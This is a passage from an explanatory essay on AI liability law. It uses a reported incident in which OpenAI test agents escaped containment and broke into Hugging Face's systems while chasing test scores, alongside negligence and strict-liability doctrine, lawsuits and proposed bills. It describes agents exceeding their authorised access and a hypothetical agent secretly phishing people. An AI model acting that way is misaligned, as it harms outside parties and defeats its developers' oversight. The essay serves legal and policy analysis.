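Critics object most to the word "rogue". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue that a model has no intent or knowledge of its own, and that its outputs result from human decisions, which investigators should examine. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which companies can be held to account. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, refers to "so-called rogue agents" and says they do what their makers program them to do. He compares the case to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car that became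 notorious for fires after rear-end collisions.

Marcus's claim is too strong if he means it literally. Nobody programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent observed that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and others refused to take part. But the case against OpenAI does not depend on Marcus's claim, because a company can be responsible for failing to contain its agents even if they did something that no employee chose or wanted.

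Calling the event an "accident" may suggest that nobody is to blame, while calling the AI "rogue" puts the blame on the machine. The experiments on AI harm gave mixed results on whether people who blame the machine blame the company less.

Describing the AI as "rogue" or as acting on its own can either obscure OpenAI's responsibility or emphasize it. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, one early headline said that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own", which presents the company as little more than the owner. But the Times article on the ignored warnings, which is among the most damaging to OpenAI, opened by saying that the company's AI "went rogue". *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) used "rogue" to report an accusation that the company knew of the danger. Once readers learn that OpenAI had warnings, the word makes the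 company look worse, just as calling an animal vicious makes its owner look worse if the owner knew and left the gate open.

The grammar of OpenAI's blog post may matter more than any single word. In it, agents "set their sights" on internal networks, divide their labour and respect one another's commands. Some human decisions are described without saying who made them, as when a security incident "was opened" or signals should have triggered a response. The post does sometimes use "we", for instance when OpenAI says it restarted the tests. California's lawyers instead wrote of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", which makes the company the attacker. Earlier research found that people assign more blame when a sentence identifies who acted, so both choices could affect how readers assign blame, even without words such as "rogue" or "accident".

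### The lawsuits

How an event is described can matter in court if the law requires someone to have known what was happening. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert and hacker, told Straight Arrow that the law on AI-enabled hacking is unclear because hacking a website is illegal only if done knowingly. He also thought OpenAI's first announcement was more public relations than apology.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. LASST is suing under California's laws against unfair competition and unauthorised access to data, and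 wants the court to forbid OpenAI from causing such intrusions again.

A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025 also prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, the excuse that critics fear. LASST would still have to show that people at OpenAI knew enough, or avoided knowing.

LASST's own loss is also indirect. The group says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI called the incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

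California's own lawsuit followed on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that public reporting and OpenAI's statements have evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, when the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and adds that OpenAI had itself been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

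The state makes two claims, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains:

- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI allegedly misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation.
- **Public nuisance.** This covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

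California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for every violation it proves. The orders matter more than the penalties, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted a very large number of violations.

The complaint is less precise about fault than its strongest phrases suggest. It accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign requires having seen it, which points to recklessness, whereas missing it is at most negligence. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta chose the harsher version in a November 22 newsletter, saying that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". The record contains evidence of both. Staff saw the signs on May 26 and June 27 and did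 not stop the work, but the leaders in charge in July seem to have missed what those signs meant.

Bonta has also called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out. Pusateri told the Associated Press that "every major AI lab" has identified the same challenge (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said that OpenAI had cooperated with Bonta's office and would continue to.

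The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some merit. By the end of September, Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, according to the Times. ITPro reports that Anthropic and Meta said their systems had "gone rogue", so OpenAI was not alone in using such language. However, the Times reported that OpenAI's models were involved in the largest known number of troubling cases, and that experts considered those cases the most serious.

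The comparison leaves open who was at fault. If every careful developer has the same trouble, perhaps no reasonable precaution would have prevented it. But if several developers release models on similar schedules with similar gaps in monitoring, they may all be careless, like the three companies in the earlier example that each sold an unsafe product because the others did. A widespread problem is also easier to foresee than a rare one. To rely on both "every major lab has this" and "a rare and unexpected confluence", OpenAI would need to explain which part was common and which was rare.

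No court has ruled on either lawsuit.

### Whether the wording weakened the investigations

Calling the agents rogue or misaligned did not stop officials from investigating the company. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of states acting together, and separate inquiries by four states, including California and Alabama. On August 24, two days before OpenAI published its technical report, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The headline called the event a data breach, a familiar kind of corporate failure.

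Officials were ready to blame OpenAI, and one got the facts wrong in doing so. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July 2026, but the model escaped during an internal test, and OpenAI had no plans to release it.

This counts against the third claim in the charge, that wording makes institutions investigate less. But as with the Boeing crashes, the event was so dramatic that officials would probably have acted whatever anyone called it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues make the subtler argument that investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved may end up building the company's defence for it, because the answer will be about a strange new technology rather than about who decided to restart the test.

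The best evidence for that is the 91-page review by METR and Redwood Research, which concentrates on how the agents collaborated. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the signs of May 26, the alert of June 27 and the takeover that responders found on July 5. METR also acknowledged that it had not assessed the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned remedies. The review therefore covers the agents in much more detail than the people in charge of them.

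But OpenAI narrowed the review by setting its terms, and it could have done that whatever words it used to describe the event. The word "misalignment" may have made the limits seem natural, since a review of misalignment examines models. That effect is smaller than the one critics describe, and nobody can separate it from the effect of the company's power to decide what outsiders would see. Carmakers in the 1920s had a similar power when they supplied newspapers with statistics about who caused collisions.

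California also complains about access to records. Its lawyers say OpenAI answered their subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, a lack of documents hindered its investigation, and the word "rogue" did not mislead it.

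Ignoring the models' behaviour would obscure part of the developer's responsibility. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, written soon after the attack became public, expressed concern that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. Someone who treats the event as an ordinary security failure might recommend better passwords and faster repairs, and miss that OpenAI had trained a model in ways that sometimes rewarded breaking out of its task. OpenAI chose to train it that way, or at least failed to notice, and investigators can discover this only by studying how the model behaves and then asking how it came to behave that way. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues are right that responsibility lies with people, but the models' conduct is some of the best evidence of what those people did.

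The wording may have more influence in unpublicized cases. Anyone can compare "a rare and unexpected confluence" with a dated list of alerts from the Hugging Face intrusion, but the public has no such list for most of the 80 or so other occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If the company describes one of those as unintended model activity, officials and reporters may have little other information.

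## Negligence and foreseeability as the dividing line

California calls the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, and OpenAI calls it unexpected. They disagree about the facts, but both descriptions fit the same rule for sorting AI harms. The rule excuses a developer for harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but not for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. It applies whether or not anyone calls the harm an accident. It would also give negligent harms their own category, which Farquhar found missing from the division between accident and misuse.

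But foreseeability alone does not settle who is to blame. A developer can foresee a harm and take reasonable care to prevent it, and the harm may still happen, just as a vase may still break in a house with small children even when the parents are careful.

### What an injured person has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose the hospital chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, a nurse gives it, and the patient dies. The patient's family sues the developer.

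The family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) explains to AI researchers that people generally owe one another reasonable care to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The developer might answer that it dealt only with the hospital and had never heard of the patient. That answer rarely works for physical injuries, because for about a century American courts have let people sue manufacturers they never dealt with. It works more often when the person suing has lost only money.

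Breach is usually the main dispute. In Rane's version, a defendant breaches by neglecting a precaution that a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken. This standard can be stricter than common behavior, since a reasonable driver does not text at the wheel, though many drivers occasionally do. The wrong dose is not itself a breach, because even a careful developer's chatbot can make mistakes. The family has to identify something the developer should have done differently, such as testing the doses, delaying the release or warning the hospital about a known weakness.

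To prove causation, the family has to show that the patient would have lived but for the breach. If no reasonable test would have revealed the dosing error, the developer's failure to test did not cause the death. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) compares legal systems and finds that all of them narrow liability further, since one careless act can have endless consequences. Foreseeability is one of the main ways they do this. The nurse's failure to question the dose may be a second cause, but it does not necessarily clear the developer, because a harm can have several legal causes.

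Finally, a negligence claim requires that someone suffered damage. If two equally careless firms release similar chatbots and only one chatbot kills a patient, only the firm that released it has to pay. Negligence claims are therefore a poor guide to which developers are careless, and critics can morally blame a careless developer before anyone dies.

### How much care is reasonable

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, Hand compared three quantities. B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

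B < P × L

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on an extra round of testing to prevent a $500 million loss. If the probability of the loss is 1%, the expected loss is $5 million, so the developer would be negligent to skip the testing. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $500,000, and the developer can skip the testing without being negligent. The threshold is 0.4%, where the expected loss equals the cost of the testing.

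This example assumes that the testing would always prevent the loss. If it caught the fault only a third of the time, its expected benefit at a probability of 1% would fall to about $1.7 million, and the developer would no longer have a duty to test.

Nobody can measure such probabilities well for a new AI system. A developer that relied only on its track record would need about 750 comparable releases without a disaster to be 95% confident that the probability was below 0.4%. No developer has released 750 comparable models, and each new model differs from the last. Expert witnesses for the two sides could give estimates of 1% and 0.1% in good faith, and the verdict would depend on which one the jury believed. The size of the loss may be just as uncertain, and estimating it requires assigning a monetary value to deaths.

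The formula is more useful when a precaution is cheap, because experts whose probability estimates differ by a factor of ten could still agree that the precaution was worth taking. OpenAI already had automated monitors that it did not use on the tests behind the Hugging Face attack. If switching them on would have cost $20,000 (an invented figure) and prevented a $500 million loss, the formula would have required OpenAI to switch them on if the probability of that loss was above 1 in 25,000.

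Negligence is easier to prove when a developer leaves out a cheap precaution than when the complaint is that it should not have built the system at all. Krueger's comparison with a builder who uses substandard materials fits the first kind of case well. His broader complaint, that competition pushes the whole industry to take unjustified risks, is harder to turn into a claim about one neglected precaution.

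The formula has also influenced claims about defective products. Courts often judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. In *Nunnally v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, as extracted by Tobacco Control Laws, Mississippi's highest court calls that test "merely a detailed version of Judge Learned Hand's negligence calculus".

### The flaming rat

Defendants can be liable for a harm even if they couldn't have predicted exactly how it would happen. Otherwise, foreseeability would excuse almost everyone. American law students learn this from *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, which Mississippi's highest court decided in 1949. Daniels, an employee, was cleaning a machine with gasoline in a small room with an open-flame gas heater. According to Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire*, gasoline dripped onto a rat inside the machine, which ran towards the heater. In the usual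 telling, the rat caught fire and ran back to the machine, and the explosion killed Daniels. His family sued the employer and won, and the court upheld the verdict.

Daniels died in an explosion, and anyone could have foreseen that gasoline near an open flame might explode, even though nobody could have foreseen the rat's role.

Abnormal Use's *The Flaming Rat Case* doubts the usual account, partly because anyone who saw the burning rat would probably have died too. In its account, the employer lost because it had not warned its staff against using gasoline near a flame, or made sure they obeyed such a warning. The two accounts are compatible. The employer had a duty to warn because an explosion was foreseeable, and a warning that staff obeyed would have prevented it whether or not a rat carried the flame.

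How generally a harm is described often decides a negligence case. "A rat on fire" is too specific, because no employer would take precautions against it. "Something goes wrong at work" is too general, because it would make every harm foreseeable without helping the employer choose precautions. "Gasoline explodes near a flame" seems about right, because a careful employer would plan for the danger at that level of detail. For AI, "the system does something harmful" is also too general. "A model trained to find security flaws attacks a computer outside the test" is specific enough that a developer would know to strengthen the isolation and watch the model.

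A harm can also be too unlikely to count as foreseeable. In *Gulf Refining Co. v. Williams* (1938), which concerned a farm worker's injury from a drum of gasoline, the Mississippi Supreme Court did not require the harm to be more probable than not, but it excluded remote possibilities. By that standard, a developer could be liable for an improbable disaster, but not merely because someone had imagined it.

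### Models that nobody can predict

Some writers think this approach fails for AI, because developers do not know what their systems will do. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. Manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but a system that learns may act in ways its manufacturer could not foresee or control. It then seems unfair to blame the manufacturer, and the machine cannot bear responsibility, so nobody is responsible.

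The argument overlooks that a developer can know a system is unpredictable without knowing what it will do next. Someone who knows their car's brakes fail at random cannot predict when they will next fail, but should not be driving it. Rane similarly argues that erratic behaviour does not exempt a person from the standard of reasonable care, and should not exempt an AI system or its "human handlers" either. A developer that cannot predict a model has more reason to limit what the model can access, monitor it and stop it at the first sign of trouble.

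Erdélyi and Erdélyi make a better version of the objection, arguing that some machine-learning systems can cause kinds of harm, not just particular incidents, that are unforeseeable in the legal sense. For example, the rhythm of a chatbot's synthetic voice could cause seizures in people with a condition that doctors had never described. No developer would have had a reason to test for that, so the proposed line would excuse the developer and leave the patients without compensation. Erdélyi and Erdélyi want a fund, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, to cover such cases.

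Most reported AI harms are less exotic, including fabricated legal citations, which people once treated as a strange surprise. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief in an American federal court citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that such inventions are a "foreseeable engineering risk" rather than an "unforeseeable accident".

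The argument relies on a simplified mathematical model of how a chatbot writes a legal brief. The model represents plain facts, sound legal argument, an unsettled legal question, and fabricated law as directions in an abstract space. At each step it takes a weighted average of everything written so far, then adds whichever type of content best matches that average. When the prompt mixes facts with an unsettled question, the model produces two pieces of fact and six of sound argument, then switches to fabrication. The switch is deterministic, so someone who knew the numbers could calculate when it would happen. A lawyer who checked the opening paragraphs would find them accurate and might stop checking just before the first invented case.

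This doesn't show that a developer could predict which real brief will contain an invented case. Restrepo and colleagues chose the directions themselves, and with other choices the switch would never happen. They also acknowledge that real language models are far more complicated. But the legal argument doesn't depend on the mathematics, because the developer only has to foresee the kind of harm. Courts in the United States, Canada and Australia have dealt with invented cases, and one brief in Colorado had nearly thirty defective citations, so any company that sells a chatbot for legal research knows to expect this kind of mistake.

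Lawyers also know about this flaw. Restrepo and colleagues direct their conclusions mainly at lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file, and say that courts have no settled doctrine for holding the software's makers liable. The better known a flaw becomes, the more easily the developer can reply that the user should have guarded against it. When both could foresee the harm, foreseeability cannot decide between them, so it matters who could more reasonably have prevented it. A customer is less able to do so than a lawyer. Rane cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for information its chatbot had made up. The airline had deployed the chatbot to serve customers, who could reasonably take its answers as true.

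### The "unavoidable accident"

California's highest court has already dealt with a similar dispute over the word "accident". The case began when a Yellow Cab taxi turned across the centre line of a Los Angeles street and another car hit it, injuring a passenger, Mrs. Butigan. The taxi driver, Bland, said the engine had stalled during the turn. Mrs. Butigan sued both drivers and the taxi company, and the jury found for all three defendants.

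The trial judge had told the jurors that the law recognises "an unavoidable or inevitable accident", for which nobody is liable. The judge defined this as one not proximately caused by negligence, and added that a defendant could not use the defence if their lack of ordinary care had caused the accident.

In *Butigan v. Yellow Cab Co* (1958), the California Supreme Court disapproved of the unavoidable accident instruction despite that definition. The court thought the idea was left over from a time when someone who directly injured another person had to pay unless they could prove "inevitable accident". In a modern negligence case, the injured person has to prove carelessness, so a defendant who calls the accident unavoidable is only denying negligence. The ordinary instructions already covered that, so this one was unnecessary.

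The court also thought the instruction was confusing and gave too much emphasis to the defendants' case. Jurors might treat unavoidability as a separate defence, decide that an unavoidable stall had caused the collision, and never consider whether the company had maintained the taxi properly or whether Bland should have taken more care. Bland knew that the engine had been stalling, and the taxi had been in the company's garage for that reason the day before. The court reversed the judgment.

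Justice Schauer dissented. He thought jurors would find an "unavoidable accident" easier to understand than an absence of negligence, and that the instruction had explained the term clearly.

*Butigan* is a rare case in which an official body concluded that wording of this kind had affected a decision. It supports the critics on a point dictionaries could not settle, because the court thought the phrase could mislead even people who had just heard the correct definition. But the court inferred the effect partly from the verdict, which seemed to go against strong evidence of carelessness, and nobody could show what the jurors would have decided without the instruction. The court also objected to the idea of an unavoidable accident, not to the word "accident" alone, which it used in its own account of the collision ("The accident happened in the daytime").

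The stalled-engine explanation resembles the one OpenAI gave when it blamed the Hugging Face attack on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events." In both cases, the cause given is a surprising event, and a listener who accepts that it was surprising may not ask what the company had done to make it more likely.

### Dividing the fault for a Tesla crash

After the Uber crash, only the person in the driver's seat faced criminal punishment. In 2025, a civil jury in Miami considered a similar mixture of failures and blamed both the driver and the manufacturer.

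In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee's conduct was plainly careless. He had pressed the accelerator to override a 45 mile-per-hour limit, and he admitted he could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out evidence against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle, but it did not warn McGee about them or brake. Tesla's manual said the automatic steering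 was only for highways and similar roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. In the three months McGee owned the car, the system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and Tesla had not significantly restricted his use of it.

Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Beth Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that the jury could reasonably find this danger was not obvious. Tesla's own surveys had shown that a significant number of consumers thought "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself.

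The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Hoodline's *Miami Judge Tells Tesla to Pay Up* (2026) reports that the jury set compensation at $129 million. Tesla's share is about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which American courts reserve for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

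The jurors' percentages had to add up to 100, like those in the German crash experiment, so Tesla's 33% doesn't mean that they thought its conduct was half as bad as McGee's. The punitive damages suggest that they considered Tesla's conduct very serious. The jurors could blame both parties because Florida law allows a harm to have several proximate causes.

The claims that went to trial were for defective design and failure to warn under strict product liability, which does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless, so the verdict was not a finding of negligence. But the plaintiffs still had to argue about which dangers were foreseeable and what Tesla could have designed differently, so the evidence was much like that in a negligence case. The victim was also unusually sympathetic, because most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were driving. Marquette University Law School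 points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing.

The verdict may still be overturned. Tesla (2025) asked the court to do so, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. Bloom refused, saying the evidence "more than supports" the jury's findings (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama supported Tesla in July 2026. If the court keeps the verdict, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Basing that limit on only Tesla's share of the compensation, as Tesla proposes, would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

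The plaintiffs answered in September that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On November 9, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### Objections to the line

Breach concerns the developer's conduct, so a plaintiff can show it without explaining why an AI system did what it did, though the lack of an explanation may still make negligence hard to prove. If emails show that nobody tested the doses a chatbot gave, a family does not have to explain which part of the chatbot produced the wrong one. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case relied on records of McGee's strikeouts, Tesla's manual and expert evidence about other possible designs.

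But the developer usually holds those records, and getting them is slow and expensive. Benavides Leon's family sued in April 2021 and waited more than four years for a verdict. Courts could help by letting juries assume that missing records would have hurt the developer's case. They already sometimes let juries infer carelessness from the event itself, if such events do not ordinarily happen when people take care. This inference would help with a chatbot that recommends an absurd dose, but less with a new kind of failure, because nobody knows how often it happens to careful developers.

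Another worry is that AI developers have publicly warned about so many dangers that almost any harm now looks foreseeable. California is using OpenAI's past warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that harm was foreseeable. If such warnings were enough to prove negligence, developers would have a reason to stop giving them, and the public would know less about the risks.

Warnings alone are not enough to prove negligence, because the claimant also has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Bloom's order quotes a Florida decision that a manufacturer is not "an insurer of all foreseeable accidents". Staying silent would not help a developer much, since courts ask what a reasonable developer would have known, and other developers and researchers would still publish warnings. The objection does show that few AI harms will be excused as unforeseeable. Most disputes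 will be about whether the developer took enough care, and the uncertain probabilities in the Hand formula matter most in those disputes.

A developer might also try to benefit from ignorance by never testing a model for dangerous abilities, so that it can truthfully say it did not know about them. English judges dealt with this in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which Rane describes. A man built a haystack near his neighbour's property, and when the neighbour repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, he said he would chance it. After it caught fire, he argued that he had acted on his own best judgment, but the court held him to the standard of a reasonable person. By that standard, a developer is negligent for skipping tests that any careful developer would run.

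Ignorance can still benefit a developer in other ways. A developer that avoids finding out about a risk may escape the more serious charge of recklessness, and it also creates fewer documents for a claimant to find. If no one in the industry studies a danger, a court may conclude that no reasonable developer would have known about it.

This last problem is part of a wider concern about industry custom. OpenAI said that every major AI lab had run into the same challenge, and jurors who hear that a practice is common may decide that it is reasonable. Following custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. Judge Hand ruled in 1932 that tugboat owners could be negligent for not supplying radios to receive storm warnings, even though few owners supplied them at the time.

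The Tesla appeal could affect how far manufacturers in Florida can rely on industry custom. In a brief listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups ask the court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". They have a point, because after a death a jury can always think of another safety feature. But if manufacturers never had to do more than their competitors, they could all avoid liability by leaving out the same precaution.

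Hindsight bias is the hardest of these problems to solve. Jurors already know that a harm happened when they decide whether it was foreseeable. That knowledge would lead them to overestimate P, the probability of harm in the Hand formula. A precaution that a careful developer reasonably rejected when it estimated P at 0.1% might then look obligatory.

A related effect is outcome bias, where people judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out worse. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 212 people, including members of the public, healthcare staff and experts in patient safety. Each participant read about three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. The researchers kept the events the same but varied whether the patient came to little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants'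 ratings of the staff's responsibility averaged 2.99 when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. Participants also chose more punitive recommendations after a death. The experts showed the bias too, though less strongly.

Participants rated the incident almost equally avoidable whether it caused little or no harm (4.02) or death (3.98). This is mildly reassuring, because avoidability is closer to foreseeability than responsibility is. However, all participants knew something had gone wrong, and Lea and colleagues had no group that judged the staff's decisions before learning that. Hindsight might therefore have raised all the avoidability ratings equally.

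Courts can limit the bias by relying on evidence from before the harm, which hindsight cannot change. The June 27 alert at OpenAI and Robbie Miller's email at Uber show what people had noticed at the time. An expert witness could also estimate the probability of harm from the developer's earlier records without knowing what happened afterward.

Before each release, developers could record which precautions they rejected, what those would have cost and how likely they thought harm was. A court could then ask whether that estimate was reasonable at the time. Developers would have a reason to underestimate the likelihood, so an outside evaluator should make the estimate or at least check it.

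## The case for liability without fault

Under a negligence rule, an injured person gets nothing if the developer took reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this is the wrong result for the most advanced AI systems, because they may stay dangerous no matter how careful their developers are. He wants those developers to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even when nobody was at fault.

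### Weil's argument

Suppose an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's computers to cheat on an internal exercise. OpenAI would have had to pay for the damage even if it had hired, trained and instructed that employee well, because vicarious liability makes employers responsible for wrongs that employees commit in doing their jobs. Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that vicarious liability does not extend to AI agents. An agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so it owes nobody a duty and cannot commit a legal wrong for which the company would be liable. Hugging Face would instead have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent.

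Lawmakers could extend vicarious liability to AI agents, but that would only partly close the gap. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by handling them too roughly at the door, because the bouncer was doing his job badly, but not if he leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. Weil compares the Hugging Face agents to the rough bouncer, because they were pursuing a high test score, as OpenAI had told them to. But an agent that had picked up a goal of its own during training would be more like the jealous bouncer, and its developer would probably owe nothing. Vicarious liability would therefore not cover some of the misalignment cases that most worry safety researchers.

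Without strict liability, victims would have to rely on negligence. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that nobody can say with confidence what reasonable care requires when developers cannot verify that a model is aligned. He also expects courts to ask too narrow a question. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, he observes, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. He predicts that they will likewise ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system while those techniques were so poor.

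American law already holds people who blast with explosives, dust crops from the air or keep wild animals strictly liable for the harm that makes those activities dangerous. If a pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, its owner has to pay even if the cage was sound. Courts apply this rule to uncommon activities that carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that developing frontier AI is such an activity. It is uncommon because few organisations can afford the computing power, but Weil expects more argument over whether the risk is great enough.

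Weil cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that reasonable care does not eliminate the risk. Writing within days of OpenAI's admission in July 2026, he called its precautions "not obviously careless". OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them, and tested them in an isolated environment, but the agents still broke in. OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, weakened this example by showing that staff had missed or dismissed warnings and left monitors off. A lawyer could now make an ordinary negligence case, but most of the evidence for it came from OpenAI. If a developer did not publish such records, a victim would know little more than Weil did in July.

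### The Rhode Island and New York bills

In 2025 Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill for cases like this one. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to steal people's identities with phishing emails, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not notice. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to identify any precaution the developer could have taken to stop the agent. Weil thinks someone should still pay the victims, and that the developer should do so if the user and anyone who modified the model are innocent.

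That bill stalled in committee, but two others follow the same principle. Four representatives introduced Rhode Island's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), and Assembly member Alex Bores introduced New York's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Both would make a developer liable if its system does something that would be negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime if a sane adult did it. Both exclude defamation.

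| | Rhode Island (H 8052) | New York (A 8833) |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the system | Whoever trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million |
| Who can claim | Anyone the system injures | Only people who were not using the model |
| When the developer is not strictly liable | A user or modifier intended the conduct or caused it through negligence | A user or modifier intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it |
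| Effect of the two defences below | They defeat every claim, including ordinary negligence | They defeat only the strict liability claim |

A developer would have a defence if its system met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. It would also have one if the system merely performed worse than the user expected, in a way that would not be wrongful in a human. Where a claim depends on what someone knew or intended, courts would presume that the system had the same state of mind as a person who acted that way. The developer could challenge that presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems have no minds.

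Both bills are less strict than the phrase "strict liability" suggests, because they still require a judgment of fault, though they apply it to the machine's conduct instead of the developer's. A pharmacist who recommended ten times the correct dose would normally be negligent, so if a hospital chatbot made the same recommendation, its developer would have to pay even after testing the doses thoroughly. But if a chatbot's voice caused seizures that no doctor could have predicted, the developer would owe nothing, because a human who spoke that way would not be negligent.

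Rhode Island's version could also help some careless developers. A company that skipped its safety tests could defeat even an ordinary negligence claim by showing that its system performed as well as a careful human. New York's version would still allow that claim.

Neither bill has become law. In March 2026, a Rhode Island committee recommended holding that state's bill for further study, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). New York's bill went to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January 2026, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

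The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model bill that is stricter but much narrower. Frontier developers would be liable without comparison to human conduct, but only for catastrophes, such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They could not argue in their defense that an AI model "acted on its own". The Hugging Face attack did far too little damage to be covered.

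### Losses larger than the developer can pay

The deterrent effect of liability stops increasing once the possible damages exceed everything a developer owns. A company worth $5 billion would be ruined by $5 billion of damage, so liability gives it no further reason to prevent its model from doing $5 trillion of damage.

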